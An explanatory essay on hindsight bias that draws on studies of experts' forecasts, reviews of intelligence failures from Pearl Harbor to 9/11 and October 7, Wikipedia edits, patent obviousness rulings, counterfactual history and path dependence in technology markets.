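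People in the baseball experiment read an essay that gave them new facts, not the outcome of an event, so the experiment also tests the curse of knowledge. Its result may be because experts connect a new fact to so much existing knowledge that they can't easily tell which part is new. A novice may find it easier to remember that a fact came from the essay.

### Checking experts' memories

Experts show less hindsight bias when researchers ask them to recall judgments they actually made. In an experiment by Gray, Beilock and Carr (2007), which Roese and Vohs describe, expert and novice baseball players swung real bats at a simulated ball. After each swing, they marked on a screen where they thought the ball would land, saw where it went, and then marked their original prediction again from memory. The experts' recalled predictions moved less toward the actual landing place than the novices'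 did.

The experts didn't necessarily have better memories. If their original predictions were more accurate, their recalled predictions had less room to move toward the outcome.

*Domain Knowledge and Hindsight Bias among Poker Players* (2013) compared the memory and hypothetical designs. Players who knew more about poker showed less hindsight bias when they recalled their own earlier judgments. When players had to say what they would have judged without knowing the outcome, their knowledge made no difference. This fits the idea that expertise helps people retrieve or rebuild their own judgments more than it helps them set aside an outcome. It also means that an expert's accurate memory of her own forecasts doesn't show that she can judge fairly what someone else should have forecast.

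Political experts did not reliably remember their own forecasts. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts over about twenty years from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on political and economic trends. They typically rated the chances of three possible outcomes on a scale from 0 to 10, so Tetlock could check their recollections against their original ratings. *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand's review of the book, reports that the experts "routinely misremembered" the probabilities they had given to events that came to pass. They tended to recall giving those events higher probabilities than they had.

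Tetlock also compared two styles of thinking, a distinction he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. *Hedgehogs* explain many events with one big theory, while *foxes* draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. According to Collins's account of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, foxes were less prone to hindsight effects. Foxes also made better forecasts, so, like the expert batters, they may have had smaller errors to begin with, which left less room for their remembered forecasts to shift toward the outcome.

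Hedgehogs were also slower to change their minds. Tetlock used Bayes' rule to calculate how much experts should have revised their beliefs after a surprise. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that foxes made 59% of the prescribed revision and hedgehogs 19%, and that in some exercises hedgehogs revised their beliefs in the wrong direction.

In an invented example, an expert is 80% sure of a theory that gives a government a 20% chance of falling within five years. She puts the chance at 60% if the theory is wrong. If the government falls, her confidence in the theory should fall to about 57% under Bayes' rule. A typical fox would lower it only to about 67%, and a typical hedgehog to about 76%.

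A false memory can make an expert less likely to revise her theory. If she wrongly recalls having given the government a 50% chance of falling, its fall no longer looks like evidence against the theory. Experts who remember a failed forecast correctly have other ways of excusing it.

### Feeling sure of having foreseen it

Researchers have tested this effect of expertise the least. Roese and Vohs expect expertise to reduce memory distortion but strengthen people's belief that they foresaw the outcome. The second prediction relies on fluency, the ease with which experts can explain an outcome, often within seconds of hearing about it.

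Roese and Vohs hypothesize that experts recall their forecasts more accurately than novices do but are also surer that they saw the outcome coming. This is plausible, and Knoll and Arkes provide some support for it. They found that people who rated their own knowledge highly showed more bias, though participants had to ignore information, not say whether they had foreseen an event. A direct test would ask experts and novices to recall their forecasts of the same events and rate how foreseeable those events had been.

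### Why expertise could help or harm

Experts have fewer gaps in their knowledge for an outcome to fill. Hertwig and colleagues tested this idea with the RAFT model, in which people who have forgotten a choice make it again using clues that learning the answer has partly changed. They simulated people choosing the larger of two German cities, using clues such as whether a city has a team in the top soccer league. Once the answer was revealed, each missing clue had a 10% chance of changing to fit it. The simulated people then chose again.

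The simulated people who started with 30% of the clues showed a bias of 34%, meaning that learning the answers removed 34% of their original errors. The bias was 5% for those who started with 90% of the clues. Because the bias is measured as a share of the original errors, the drop isn't just due to better-informed people making fewer errors to begin with.

In the model, experts are protected because they have few gaps in their knowledge, and in another simulation even false knowledge reduced the bias. A person who wrongly believes that a city has no top soccer team has no gap for the answer to fill. But this result largely follows from the model's assumption that outcomes change only what people do not know. Real experts can also reinterpret facts they already knew.

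Hertwig and colleagues use Robert Falcon Scott's expedition to suggest how knowledge might protect a historian from hindsight bias. Scott and his companions reached the South Pole in January 1912 and died on the way back. The historian Roland Huntford criticized many of Scott's decisions and asked how the party could have been so unprepared for the cold. Susan Solomon, an atmospheric scientist, compared the expedition's weather records with 17 years of data from Antarctic weather stations. She concluded that the party had met an extremely rare cold spell and that Scott's plan would have worked in a normal year. Someone who knows what the weather is usually like can see that the expedition might have ended differently.

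Knowledge gives experts more ways to explain an outcome after the fact. An aviation analyst can connect an airline's bankruptcy to fuel contracts, aircraft leases and a rival's new routes. Whether her knowledge reduces hindsight bias probably depends on whether she also knows about indebted airlines that survived.

Experts have more reputation to protect, so they have stronger motives to claim they foresaw an outcome or to deny that anyone could have. Little of the research on expertise separates the effects of these motives from those of knowledge, and experts in an anonymous online study have less reputation at stake than a pundit or an expert witness.

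Feedback may matter more than years of experience. Roese and Vohs note that weather forecasters, chess players and accountants get frequent, clear feedback on their judgments, while political experts, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists get less of it, and what they get is vaguer. A weather forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained, and can soon check hundreds of such forecasts. Tetlock's experts often waited years for an answer, long enough to forget what they had said.

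Forensic psychiatrists don't fit this explanation well, since they may never learn whether a released prisoner offends again. Weber and colleagues suggest that peers, lawyers and judges regularly challenge the psychiatrists' assessments. Such challenges can teach psychiatrists to separate what they knew from what they learned later, even if they don't show whether the original estimates were right.

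## Judging intelligence failures, from Pearl Harbor to 9/11 and after

Intelligence analysts rarely get the quick, clear feedback that weather forecasters get. After a successful surprise attack, a public inquiry reviews their work, and its members already know where, when and how the enemy struck. To judge the analysts fairly, the members have to work out what someone without that knowledge could have concluded.

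### Signals and noise

When Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, American codebreakers were already reading its diplomatic messages. The Navy removed the fleet's commander, Admiral Husband Kimmel, and lowered his rank. A congressional committee later collected 39 volumes of evidence. The committee's majority argued in its report, which History News Network quotes, that with greater imagination "someone should have concluded" that Pearl Harbor was a likely target.

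Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, gave a different explanation in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). In her terms, a *signal* is information that points to a particular danger, and *noise* is the irrelevant or conflicting information around it. According to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, the noise in 1941 included intelligence pointing to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, as well as earlier false alarms that had lowered America's guard. Stanford University Press's page for *Pearl Harbor* adds that the information was split among several agencies and that secrecy rules kept some of it from circulating.

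In September 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report exactly where ships lay in Pearl Harbor. Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, and some officers in Washington thought the Japanese were merely being thorough. Now that we know about the attack, the request looks like a search for targets. Wohlstetter wrote that "after the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear", whereas beforehand it has conflicting meanings.

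Noise was only part of the explanation. In the book's foreword, the economist Thomas Schelling blamed "a poverty of expectations", meaning that officials fixated on a few familiar dangers. Kimmel reportedly admitted in private that he never thought the Japanese could pull off such an attack so far from home, an assumption that sorting the signals better would not have corrected.

Fischhoff says in *Judgment and Decision Making* that Wohlstetter's book strongly influenced his dissertation, which contained the 1975 experiments. In *Hindsight* (1974), a report on the same work, he begins with Kimmel and with an Oregon prison warden named Cupp. Cupp's prison had let a convicted murderer, Carl Bowles, out on an overnight pass, and Bowles fled. A local newspaper wrote that his record, "as we read it now", showed he could not be trusted. Yet Bowles had been a model prisoner, which would have seemed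 reassuring if he had come back and looked like a trick only because he did not. Fischhoff's students likewise judged which facts mattered in the Gurka war according to the ending they had read.

Fischhoff reasons that the remedy for Pearl Harbor depends on whether Kimmel could have seen the attack coming. If he could have, the Navy needed better officers. If not, it needed to spend more on detecting surprises or being ready for them.

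### A good warning sign that is usually wrong

Even a sign that precedes most attacks can be a poor predictor, because attacks are rare. In an invented example, an agency watches a hostile government for 10,000 days, or about 27 years, and the government launches ten attacks in that time. For each day, the agency records whether there was an unusual burst of radio traffic the day before.

| | Attack the next day | No attack the next day | Total |
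|---|---|---|---|
| Burst of radio traffic | 9 | 491 | 500 |
| No burst | 1 | 9,499 | 9,500 |

An attack followed only 9 of the 500 bursts. A burst is still informative, because it raises the chance of an attack from 0.1% to 1.8%, but an agency that predicted an attack after every burst would be wrong about once every three weeks. An inquiry that studies only the ten attacks will find a burst before nine of them, and may ask how anyone could have ignored what looks like a reliable sign.

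In *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, Fischhoff observes that people tend to notice the cases where two things occur together, as when rain follows cloud seeding, and neglect the others. He adds that any fallible system makes errors of both kinds. For example, a welfare system that never paid a cheat would probably turn away many people who deserved help. Similarly, an intelligence agency that was never surprised would probably raise many false alarms.

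A low probability doesn't always justify doing nothing. Even at a probability of 1.8%, an alert that would prevent all the damage is worth ordering if an attack would cost more than about 56 times as much as the alert. The radio example therefore excuses an analyst who failed to predict an attack more readily than an official who refused a cheap precaution. Waiting may bring better information, but it leaves less time to respond. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits Pearl Harbor, models the choice between warning now and waiting, based on the signals, the prior probability of each scenario and the speed of the crisis.

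### Analysts, readers and overseers

Richards Heuer, a CIA officer, applied Fischhoff's findings to his own profession in a 1978 article, which the CIA (1999) later published as a chapter of his book on the psychology of analysis. He argued that hindsight misleads three groups of people. Analysts remember their estimates as better than they were. Readers of intelligence reports underrate how much they learned from them. Overseers, who investigate after a failure, exaggerate how predictable the event was. He concluded that analysts' judgments are neither as good as the analysts think nor as bad as others believe.

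Heuer supported the claim about analysts with the forecasts of Nixon's trips, and the claim about overseers with the Gurka war. For the claim about readers, he used an experiment in which about 320 people answered 75 almanac questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. One group then saw 25 new questions with the correct answers marked, and had to answer as if they hadn't been told. They gave the correct answer a higher probability than they plausibly would have without help on 19 of the 25 questions in one run of the experiment, and on 20 in another. A policymaker who finishes a report and thinks "I knew most of that" may be making the same mistake. The effect may be weaker for intelligence reports, though, because they often leave readers unsure what to believe, while an almanac answer is settled.

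Heuer overstated one figure when he wrote that knowing an outcome roughly doubled its perceived probability. In Fischhoff's experiments it roughly doubled the odds, which is a smaller increase.

The Defense Department's research agency, not the CIA, paid for the hindsight experiments, and the participants were students. Heuer found several CIA analysts who had put numbers on their estimates and asked them to recall the numbers. He admitted that the conditions were far from ideal and the results were not clear-cut, but he thought they tended to support the experiments. He still expected the biases to be stronger in foreign affairs professionals, whose careers depend on seeming accurate. Tetlock's experts did misremember their forecasts, but they were political commentators and advisers, and Heuer's handful of analysts adds little to that evidence.

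Another agency paper, the CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen*, says that critics exaggerate how well they would have handled the analysis. The experiments make this plausible, though the CIA has an obvious interest in saying so.

### The 9/11 Commission's attempt to allow for hindsight

On September 11, 2001, al Qaeda hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon and killed nearly 3,000 people. The 9/11 Commission published its report in July 2004. Chapter 11, *Foresight—and Hindsight*, quotes Wohlstetter on signals. The commissioners wrote that before judging others, they had asked themselves whether insights that seem apparent now would have been meaningful at the time.

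The 9/11 commissioners also tried to reconstruct how the threat had looked at the time. Before the attacks, al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans. As far as the commissioners could tell, no polling organization asked about terrorism in a major national survey in 2000 or the first eight months of 2001. Richard Clarke, the White House's chief counterterrorism adviser, testified that there were tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of warnings about terrorism. A week before the attacks, he urged the national security adviser to imagine the day after a strike that killed hundreds of Americans, far fewer than died on 9/11.

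Some officials had thought of aircraft as weapons. In August 1999 the Federal Aviation Administration's intelligence office listed a suicide hijacking among its scenarios, but judged it unlikely because it would give hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon, but dropped the idea as distracting and too unrealistic. These documents stand out to someone who knows about 9/11, but in 1999 decades of hijackings supported the theory that hijackers wanted hostages.

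The same chapter lists ten "operational opportunities" that the CIA and the FBI missed between January 2000 and August 2001. Elsewhere the report says that the attacks "should not have come as a surprise", a line quoted in History.com's *9/11 Commission*. A reader could easily conclude that competent agencies would have stopped the attacks.

Richard Posner, a federal judge, made this objection in a review for *The New York Times* in August 2004 and expanded it into a book. He argued that missed chances are easy to find once the ending is known, and that people are then tempted to blame how the agencies were organized, when the attackers' skill, bad luck and the huge number of possible targets may explain as much. *U.S. Intelligence Organization and Policy*, a 2008 review of his books, describes the limits he saw in intelligence work. Agencies lack information, the information they have is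 scattered, and any large body of it supports many interpretations, only one of which will later seem obvious. Posner also opposed the Commission's main remedy, a single director over all the intelligence agencies, because a unified organization might settle on one wrong interpretation.

The list of ten opportunities is open to Posner's criticism. Each item is on the list because it concerned people who turned out to be involved in al Qaeda's plots. In August 2001 the CIA told President Bush that the FBI was conducting 70 full investigations related to al Qaeda. A fair test of how the agencies handled leads would also include the other leads they dropped and how many of those led nowhere.

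But the commissioners claim less in the chapter than the list suggests. Two of the hijackers, Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi, had entered the United States in January 2000 after the CIA lost track of them in Bangkok. The commissioners thought that putting the two men on a watchlist would probably not have prevented the attacks by itself, since al Qaeda adapted when some of its operatives could not get into the country. They also report that Clarke admitted his policy advice would not have prevented 9/11 even if the new administration had adopted it at once. Falkenrath (2004), a former White House homeland security adviser, made nearly the opposite complaint to Posner's. He found that the report's discussion of failures did not explain how different policies could have prevented the attacks or which officials were responsible.

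Posner showed that the attacks were hard to foresee. *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks* (Anderson, 2005) reports that he also concluded the country had probably already reached the limits of what it could do to prevent serious surprise attacks. Hindsight bias does not support that conclusion, which is itself a forecast and needs evidence about what agencies can achieve.

### When hindsight becomes an excuse

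An official can blame criticism on hindsight bias after any failure, including one caused by carelessness. But even if the critics are biased, the official's estimate may have been wrong.

Critics who want to avoid hindsight bias can look for complaints written before the attack. The political scientist Amy Zegart found a dozen unclassified studies of American intelligence and counterterrorism from 1991 to 2001, which together made 340 recommendations. Of these, 268 led to no action and only 35 were fully carried out (Zegart, 2007). She found that 84% of the 340 concerned four problems that the later inquiries also blamed, including poor sharing of information and weak human intelligence.

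Those panels made their complaints before 9/11, so hindsight cannot explain them. It could still have affected Zegart's judgment that the panels had been "on target", because she sorted their proposals after the attacks. The four problems are also so broad that almost any study of a large bureaucracy might mention some of them. Her count is good evidence that the agencies ignored known weaknesses, but much weaker evidence that repairing them would have stopped the plot.

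Erik Dahl, a scholar of intelligence and former naval intelligence officer, compared failures with successes in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013). One success was the Battle of Midway, six months after Pearl Harbor, when Navy codebreakers worked out where the Japanese would strike and the admirals believed them. Dahl argues that general warnings seldom prevent an attack, and that agencies need precise intelligence about a particular plot and officials willing to act on it. On this view, blaming the noise that obscured the warnings excuses agencies too easily, because it suggests that they already had the vital information and could not reasonably have spotted it. Often they did not have it and should have looked for it.

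The 9/11 Commission's strongest evidence concerns a method that American intelligence developed after Pearl Harbor to guard against surprise. Analysts would imagine how an enemy might attack, list the telltale signs, collect intelligence on them, and prepare defenses. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center never did this for aircraft used as weapons. The Commission believed that such an analysis would soon have shown that the terrorists needed a suicide operative who could fly a large jet, which would have made flight training an obvious sign to watch for. A July 2001 FBI report of possible terrorist interest in flight training in Arizona had no effect on warnings. Neither did the FBI's arrest in August of Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a Minnesota flight school, although the CIA's leaders heard about it in a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly".

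The Commission's prediction of what the analysis would have shown is suspect because the people making it already knew the outcome. But even someone who could not have foreseen 9/11 could see that the center had not used its own method, even though suicide attacks were already a main tactic of Middle Eastern terrorists.

Poor information sharing can also be a real failure, even if every analyst behaved sensibly. In the radio example, suppose a second agency follows another sign, such as diplomats' families leaving for home, which is exactly as informative as the burst of radio traffic and independent of it apart from their connection with attacks. Each agency would put the chance of attack at 1.8%. Someone who saw both signs on the same day would put it at about 25%, but if the agencies don't share what they know, each will reasonably do nothing.

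Posner's side can reply that the calculation assumes someone already knows which two signs matter. Suppose the agencies follow another 30 signs that have nothing to do with attacks, and each appears on about 5% of days. These signs make 435 possible pairs, so on an average day about one pair will coincide by chance. If the agencies shared everything, analysts would have to consider these coincidences too. Sharing helps most when someone has decided beforehand which combinations would be dangerous, as the method developed after Pearl Harbor required.

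There is some evidence that better sharing was possible. In December 1999, after Jordan arrested 16 al Qaeda terrorists and a customs agent caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives in from Canada, even the FBI shared information freely, and warnings reached local police departments and airport managers. The Commission presents this as proof that the government could mobilize. But officials were already nervous about computer failures at the new year, and Ressam's arrest had made the threat concrete. They were alarmed in the summer of 2001 too, but no arrest had made that threat as vivid.

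### What was on record, and what competed with it

To tell a real failure from one that only looks like a failure in hindsight, an inquiry can establish which documents existed before the attack, who wrote and received them, and which other warnings competed for their attention. Fischhoff recommended in 1974 that investigators ask whether there was an error before asking who made it, and then look for records of the original deliberations. He also suggested disguising a case like that of a warden who issued a prisoner a pass, and sending it to other wardens to see whether they would have done the same.

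Heuer suggested that overseers ask whether the opposite outcome would have seemed predictable from the same information. If Japan had attacked Siberia instead of Pearl Harbor, an inquiry could have found signals of that too. The case against Kimmel for failing to predict the target is therefore weak, though this leaves open whether he should have been better prepared for an unlikely attack.

The test gives different results for different parts of the 9/11 story. The suicide hijacking scenario was on record, but the people who raised it called it unlikely and gave a reason, and it competed with reports of bombs, hostage-taking and truck attacks. The failure to predict it looks like an error mostly because of hindsight. The handling of Hazmi is harder to excuse. In late 1999 working-level intelligence officials suspected that he and Mihdhar belonged to "an operational cadre". In March 2000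 Bangkok reported Hazmi's full name and that he had flown to Los Angeles, and the Commission found no evidence that anyone told the FBI. Telling the FBI that a suspected terrorist had entered the country made sense whatever he was planning, so this criticism doesn't depend on knowing what he later did. The CIA's competing work and its exhaustion after the new-year alert help explain the lapse but don't justify it.

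Hamas gunmen from Gaza killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel on October 7, 2023. As *The New York Times* reported that November, Israeli intelligence had obtained a detailed Hamas plan for such an attack more than a year earlier. In July 2023 an analyst warned in writing that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, but an officer in the army's Gaza division dismissed the scenario as imaginary. The Israeli army and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, published summaries of their inquiries in February and March 2025. The army's inquiry concluded that officers had wrongly believed that Hamas did not want a large war.

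An enemy's plan is weak evidence of an attack by itself, because armies draw up many plans they never use. Israel was also watching Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank. But the exercise was a second sign, and the analyst connected it to the plan in a dated message that reached someone with authority. Hindsight bias is a poor reason to dismiss that warning. The signs on the last night are less clear. Phones in Gaza began using dozens of Israeli SIM cards, but officials say Hamas had activated such cards before without attacking. That fits the radio example, in which one sign justifies a precaution but not a prediction. In both inquiries the responsible organizations investigated themselves, so their choice of which documents to publish also matters.

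### How Americans remembered the risk

People who judge officials also have to remember what they themselves used to think. In November 2001, Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans to estimate the probability of eight events in the next 12 months (*Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*, 2003). Five concerned terrorism, such as being injured in an attack, and three were ordinary risks, such as being a victim of violent crime other than terrorism.

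In late 2002, Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues resurveyed a nationally representative sample. *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks* (2005) reports that people's estimates had changed in ways that fitted the experiences they described, as they should when people learn. But people did not recognize the change, and their memories of their earlier estimates showed hindsight bias. An intensive procedure meant to restore their earlier view failed. The original answers were on file, so this is stronger evidence than a survey that only asks people how their views have changed.

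Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Recollection Bias and the Combat of Terrorism*, asked people between 2002 and 2004 how their estimates of future terrorism compared with those they had held before September 11. More than half said their estimates had not risen. Viscusi and Zeckhauser had no record of the earlier estimates, but they infer that many of these people were misremembering, partly because government spending and insurance markets had reacted as if the danger were much greater. (They use "recollection bias" more loosely than researchers do in the memory models.) Some respondents may have been right, since a person could have worried all along or trusted the new security measures. Those who misremembered may find it easy to blame officials for having worried less than they now believe they themselves did.

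Emotion also affected these judgments of the past. Before answering, half of the people in the follow-up survey did an exercise that heightened fear, anger or sadness. Fischhoff and colleagues report that the exercise had them reread what they had written in November 2001 about the attacks. Fear raised their estimates of risk and anger lowered them, for both the year ahead and the year just past. Inquiries into attacks usually begin while many people are still afraid and angry.

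## Stories and alternative histories of technological change

Official inquiries can demand the warnings that agencies received before an attack, but historians of an invention have to work with whatever papers survive. Successful companies keep archives and their founders publish memoirs, while a rival that went bankrupt may leave few records. Writers therefore tend to start from the technology that succeeded and work backward, which can mislead readers even if everyone's memory is accurate.

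### False causes and missing losers

The essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb popularized the term *narrative fallacy* in *The Black Swan* (2007) for people's habit of linking facts into an explanation that the facts do not support. For example, a magazine profile might accurately report that a founder left college, slept at the office and then built a popular phone. Readers will probably conclude that boldness and hard work led to the phone's success, but they cannot check this from the profile because it leaves out the founders who did the same and failed.

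*Whig history* is an older term, from Herbert Butterfield's *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931). The Whigs were a British party that championed Parliament against the king. Butterfield criticized fellow historians who divided people of the past into friends and enemies of progress and told history as a march toward the present. A Whig history of the bicycle would treat the high-wheeled machines of the 1870s as a clumsy step toward the modern kind. Riders at the time had a good reason to buy them, because the pedals turned the front wheel directly and a bigger wheel went farther with each turn of the pedals.

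Neither of these is the same as hindsight bias. The airline forecaster might look up her 20% and then read a book that blames the bankruptcy on an arrogant chief executive. If the real cause was a bad fuel contract, she now has a false belief about the cause, but she still knows what she forecast and may still think the failure was unlikely. An analyst could also correctly blame the fuel contract but wrongly believe she saw the danger at the time. A Whig historian may know that people expected a different outcome, but leave out their reasons because those people turned out to be wrong.

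The errors often occur together, because a neat causal story makes an outcome seem inevitable whether or not the story is true. Each takes different evidence to correct. An old forecast can show someone that she misremembers what she expected, but to learn why the airline failed, she would need to look at other airlines with similar contracts or executives.

### Encyclopedia articles before and after the event

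Wikipedia keeps the old versions of its articles, so researchers can compare what people wrote about a subject before an event with what they wrote afterward.

Von der Beck's dissertation, *I knew it all along* (2018), builds on a study in which she and her colleagues compared earlier and later versions of articles about many kinds of event. Most of the articles showed no sign of hindsight bias. The exception was articles about disasters, whose later versions made the event look more likely and more foreseeable than the earlier versions had. This may be because disasters create a particularly strong demand for explanations.

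Writers should update a Wikipedia article on a nuclear power plant after a meltdown, and they can reasonably add safety warnings that had seemed unimportant before. But the article becomes misleading if it leaves out the reassuring reports that appeared at the same time. Wikipedia's rules on verifiable sources and a neutral point of view do little to prevent this because, as von der Beck points out, hindsight distorts the search for sources. A writer can support every sentence with a reliable source and still produce a one-sided article because she never looked for contrary evidence.

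Later studies disagree about how common hindsight bias is in written work. One group of researchers surveyed people before and after a state election and had others rate the Wikipedia articles from the same two periods. Only the people surveyed showed hindsight bias. But *What determines hindsight bias in written work?* (Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst, 2022) examined 40 real articles and found the bias in articles about various events. The results may differ because elections need less explaining, since everyone knows beforehand that somebody will win.

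Meuer and colleagues also had 720 people write or edit articles across three experiments. The articles contained more bias when the event made people want an explanation and when the writers had verifiable information about its causes. The experiments did not support the idea that content rules make a difference. Histories of famous inventions may be prone to the same bias, because many readers want to know why an invention succeeded and many people are willing to offer an explanation. Nobody seems to have tested this on articles about technology.

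Reading a biased article about an event also produced hindsight bias in people who had never heard of the event, and increased it in people who already had the bias. In a related experiment, German and Vietnamese participants read the article on the Fukushima nuclear plant as it stood either before the 2011 disaster or eight weeks after the disaster began. The later version, with its explanations, made the disaster seem more inevitable and more foreseeable, even though the participants already knew about it.

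In two of von der Beck's studies, a plausible guess about what had happened produced about as much hindsight bias as firm knowledge did. A journalist who assumes that a new kind of battery will replace the old one could therefore start to describe the change as inevitable before it has happened.

### Whether an invention was obvious

American law does not allow a patent on an invention that would have been obvious, when the application was filed, to a person with ordinary skill in the field. Patent officials and judges therefore have to decide whether an invention would have been obvious before anyone had made it. The legal scholar Gregory Mandel explains in *A Nonobvious Comparison* (2016) that the rule exists because people will make obvious advances without the reward of a patent. He also explains that the rule is hard to apply because neither Congress nor the courts have ever defined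 "obvious", and because a judge with no technical training has to imagine the thoughts of an engineer who does not know about the invention.

Mandel (2006), in *Patently Non-Obvious*, tested whether knowing about an invention makes it seem more obvious. Some participants learned about a technical problem and the existing technology, while others also learned the inventor's solution. Those who knew the solution were more likely to judge that a solution would have been obvious. The effect was larger than in other kinds of legal judgment, and explicitly warning participants about hindsight bias did not reduce it. Mandel concluded that the rule against patenting obvious inventions may often be too strict, contrary to critics who thought the system granted too many patents.

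The experiment doesn't show which group was right. Participants who had not seen the invention could only judge whether some solution would have occurred to an engineer, and those who couldn't think of one themselves may have underestimated what a skilled person would have thought of. The other participants had seen a specific solution, and even a clever solution can look simple once explained. The right answer probably lies between the two groups' answers, and finding it would require giving the problem to engineers.

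According to a 2006 summary on the patent-law site 271 Blog, Mandel's article showed that judges were as prone to the bias as jurors, and that patent examiners did only about 0.2 standard deviations better. These comparisons appear to rest partly on earlier research as well as his experiment. Judges get little practice with patent trials, which the average district court holds only once every seven years, according to one witness before Congress. When Mandel compared decisions by the patent office and the courts in 2016, he found that similar decision-makers often disagreed about obviousness, with only tentative signs that technical training slightly reduces hindsight bias.

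American courts had tried to control the bias by requiring anyone who challenged a patent on a combination of known elements to point to some teaching, suggestion or motivation to combine them. This rule works a little like a dated record, because the reason must have existed before the invention. But people rarely write down ideas that everyone in their field takes for granted, so the rule can protect patents on trivial combinations. In 2007 the Supreme Court rejected a rigid version of it in *KSR v. Teleflex*. Mandel's results had suggested that neither this rule nor the Supreme Court's framework solved the hindsight problem.

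Another approach is to delay revealing the invention for as long as possible. 271 Blog (2006) described Mandel's proposal to decide obviousness separately, where possible, from the rest of the case. Smart & Biggar's *Avoiding the hindsight trap in the context of a patent obviousness analysis* outlines a similar suggestion for expert witnesses from the English judge Richard Arnold. Experts would first describe what people in the field generally knew, then read the earlier documents and say which steps toward solving the problem would have been obvious, and only then see the patent.

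Even that procedure has a weakness, because lawyers who know the invention choose the documents. They may hand the expert the three old papers, out of thousands, that happen to lead to the invention.

### Imagining a different ending

People who worry about Whig history often recommend thinking about how things could have gone differently. This can correct an exaggerated sense of inevitability, but it can also make the actual outcome seem less likely than it was.

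In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) asked professional observers of world politics about subjects including the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba but settled peacefully. The observers judged when a peaceful ending had become inevitable and when every violent ending had become impossible. The two answers should have been the same, since peace was inevitable only once war was impossible, but they were inconsistent.

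The answers probably conflict because each question brings different evidence to mind. Someone who thinks about when peace became certain remembers the leaders' caution and the private messages between them. Someone who thinks about when war became impossible remembers the American spy plane shot down over Cuba. The mismatch shows that at least one of a person's answers was wrong, but not which one.

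Tetlock and Lebow also had some of the observers imagine the violent endings in detail, dividing them into specific possibilities, such as a war that stayed near Cuba or one that spread. This led them to rate violent endings as more probable, and sometimes their probabilities for peace and war added up to more than 100%.

In an invented example, an expert thinks that on October 20, 1962, the chance of peace was 70%. She then considers four kinds of war separately and gives them 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, which makes 50% for war and 120% altogether. Dividing everything by 1.2 would make her numbers consistent and lower the chance of peace to 58%. But she would have no more evidence for 58% than she had for 70%, because she learned nothing new about 1962 and only thought of more ways war could have started.

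A *covering law* is a general rule, such as "nuclear powers don't go to war with each other", that explains particular events. Experts who were strongly committed to such a law, and who preferred settled explanations, were more likely to reject claims that history had nearly gone another way. But many experts could still surprise themselves by thinking through a particular alternative. Tetlock and Lebow concluded that good judgment means balancing the conflicting intuitions that come from asking why something happened and why the alternatives did not.

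Someone who lists twenty ways the smartphone could have failed will find its success more surprising with each one, although the length of the list depends mostly on how much time she spends on it. She can take the same precaution here by also estimating the chance of success and checking that all her estimates add up to 100%. This will catch inconsistencies, but her estimates can still be far from the truth.

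### Running the same market several times

Researchers can measure contingency, the degree to which an outcome could have been different, if they can run the same process more than once. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) did this with a website where 14,341 participants could listen to pop songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

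All eight worlds had the same 48 songs and the same kind of listeners, so the differences between them came from chance and from listeners' influence on one another. Salganik and colleagues measured unpredictability by comparing each song's share of downloads across the worlds. Stronger social influence made success both more unequal and harder to predict. One song that finished 26th among listeners who saw no download counts came first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still mattered, since the strongest songs seldom flopped and the weakest seldom became hits, but a song of middling quality could finish almost anywhere.

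A critic writing in the world where that song came first would easily have explained its success by its melody or its timing. To discover the mistake, the critic would have had to see the other seven worlds, because comparing songs within that one world would only have confirmed that this song was the most popular there.

A follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested whether a false impression of popularity could make songs popular. In an experiment with 12,207 participants, the researchers inverted the songs' true popularity ranking, so that listeners saw the least popular songs at the top. Most songs' false popularity became real over time, but some of the best songs recovered.

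Most technologies differ from songs in ways that could make their success either more or less predictable. Listeners on the music website could download a song for free in seconds, whereas an airline can test an engine and calculate its running costs before choosing it. A clearly better engine should therefore win more often than a slightly better song. But a telephone, unlike a song, is useless if nobody else has one. When each new user makes a product more useful to others, an early lead can matter far more than it did for the songs.

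### The case for contingency

Economists call a process *path-dependent* if its result depends on the order of earlier events, including ones that seemed minor at the time. In a simple model, two equally good machines start with one owner each, and every new buyer copies an existing owner picked at random. Half the time, the first three buyers all choose the same machine. That machine then has four of the five owners and a 94% chance of ending up with more than half of a large market, up from 50% at the start.

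In this model, every final split of the market is equally likely, yet the shares settle as the market grows. An observer who arrives late would see one machine with a large and stable lead and might reasonably look for technical advantages, though it has none. The outcome became likely after the first few purchases, which nobody at the time would have thought worth recording.

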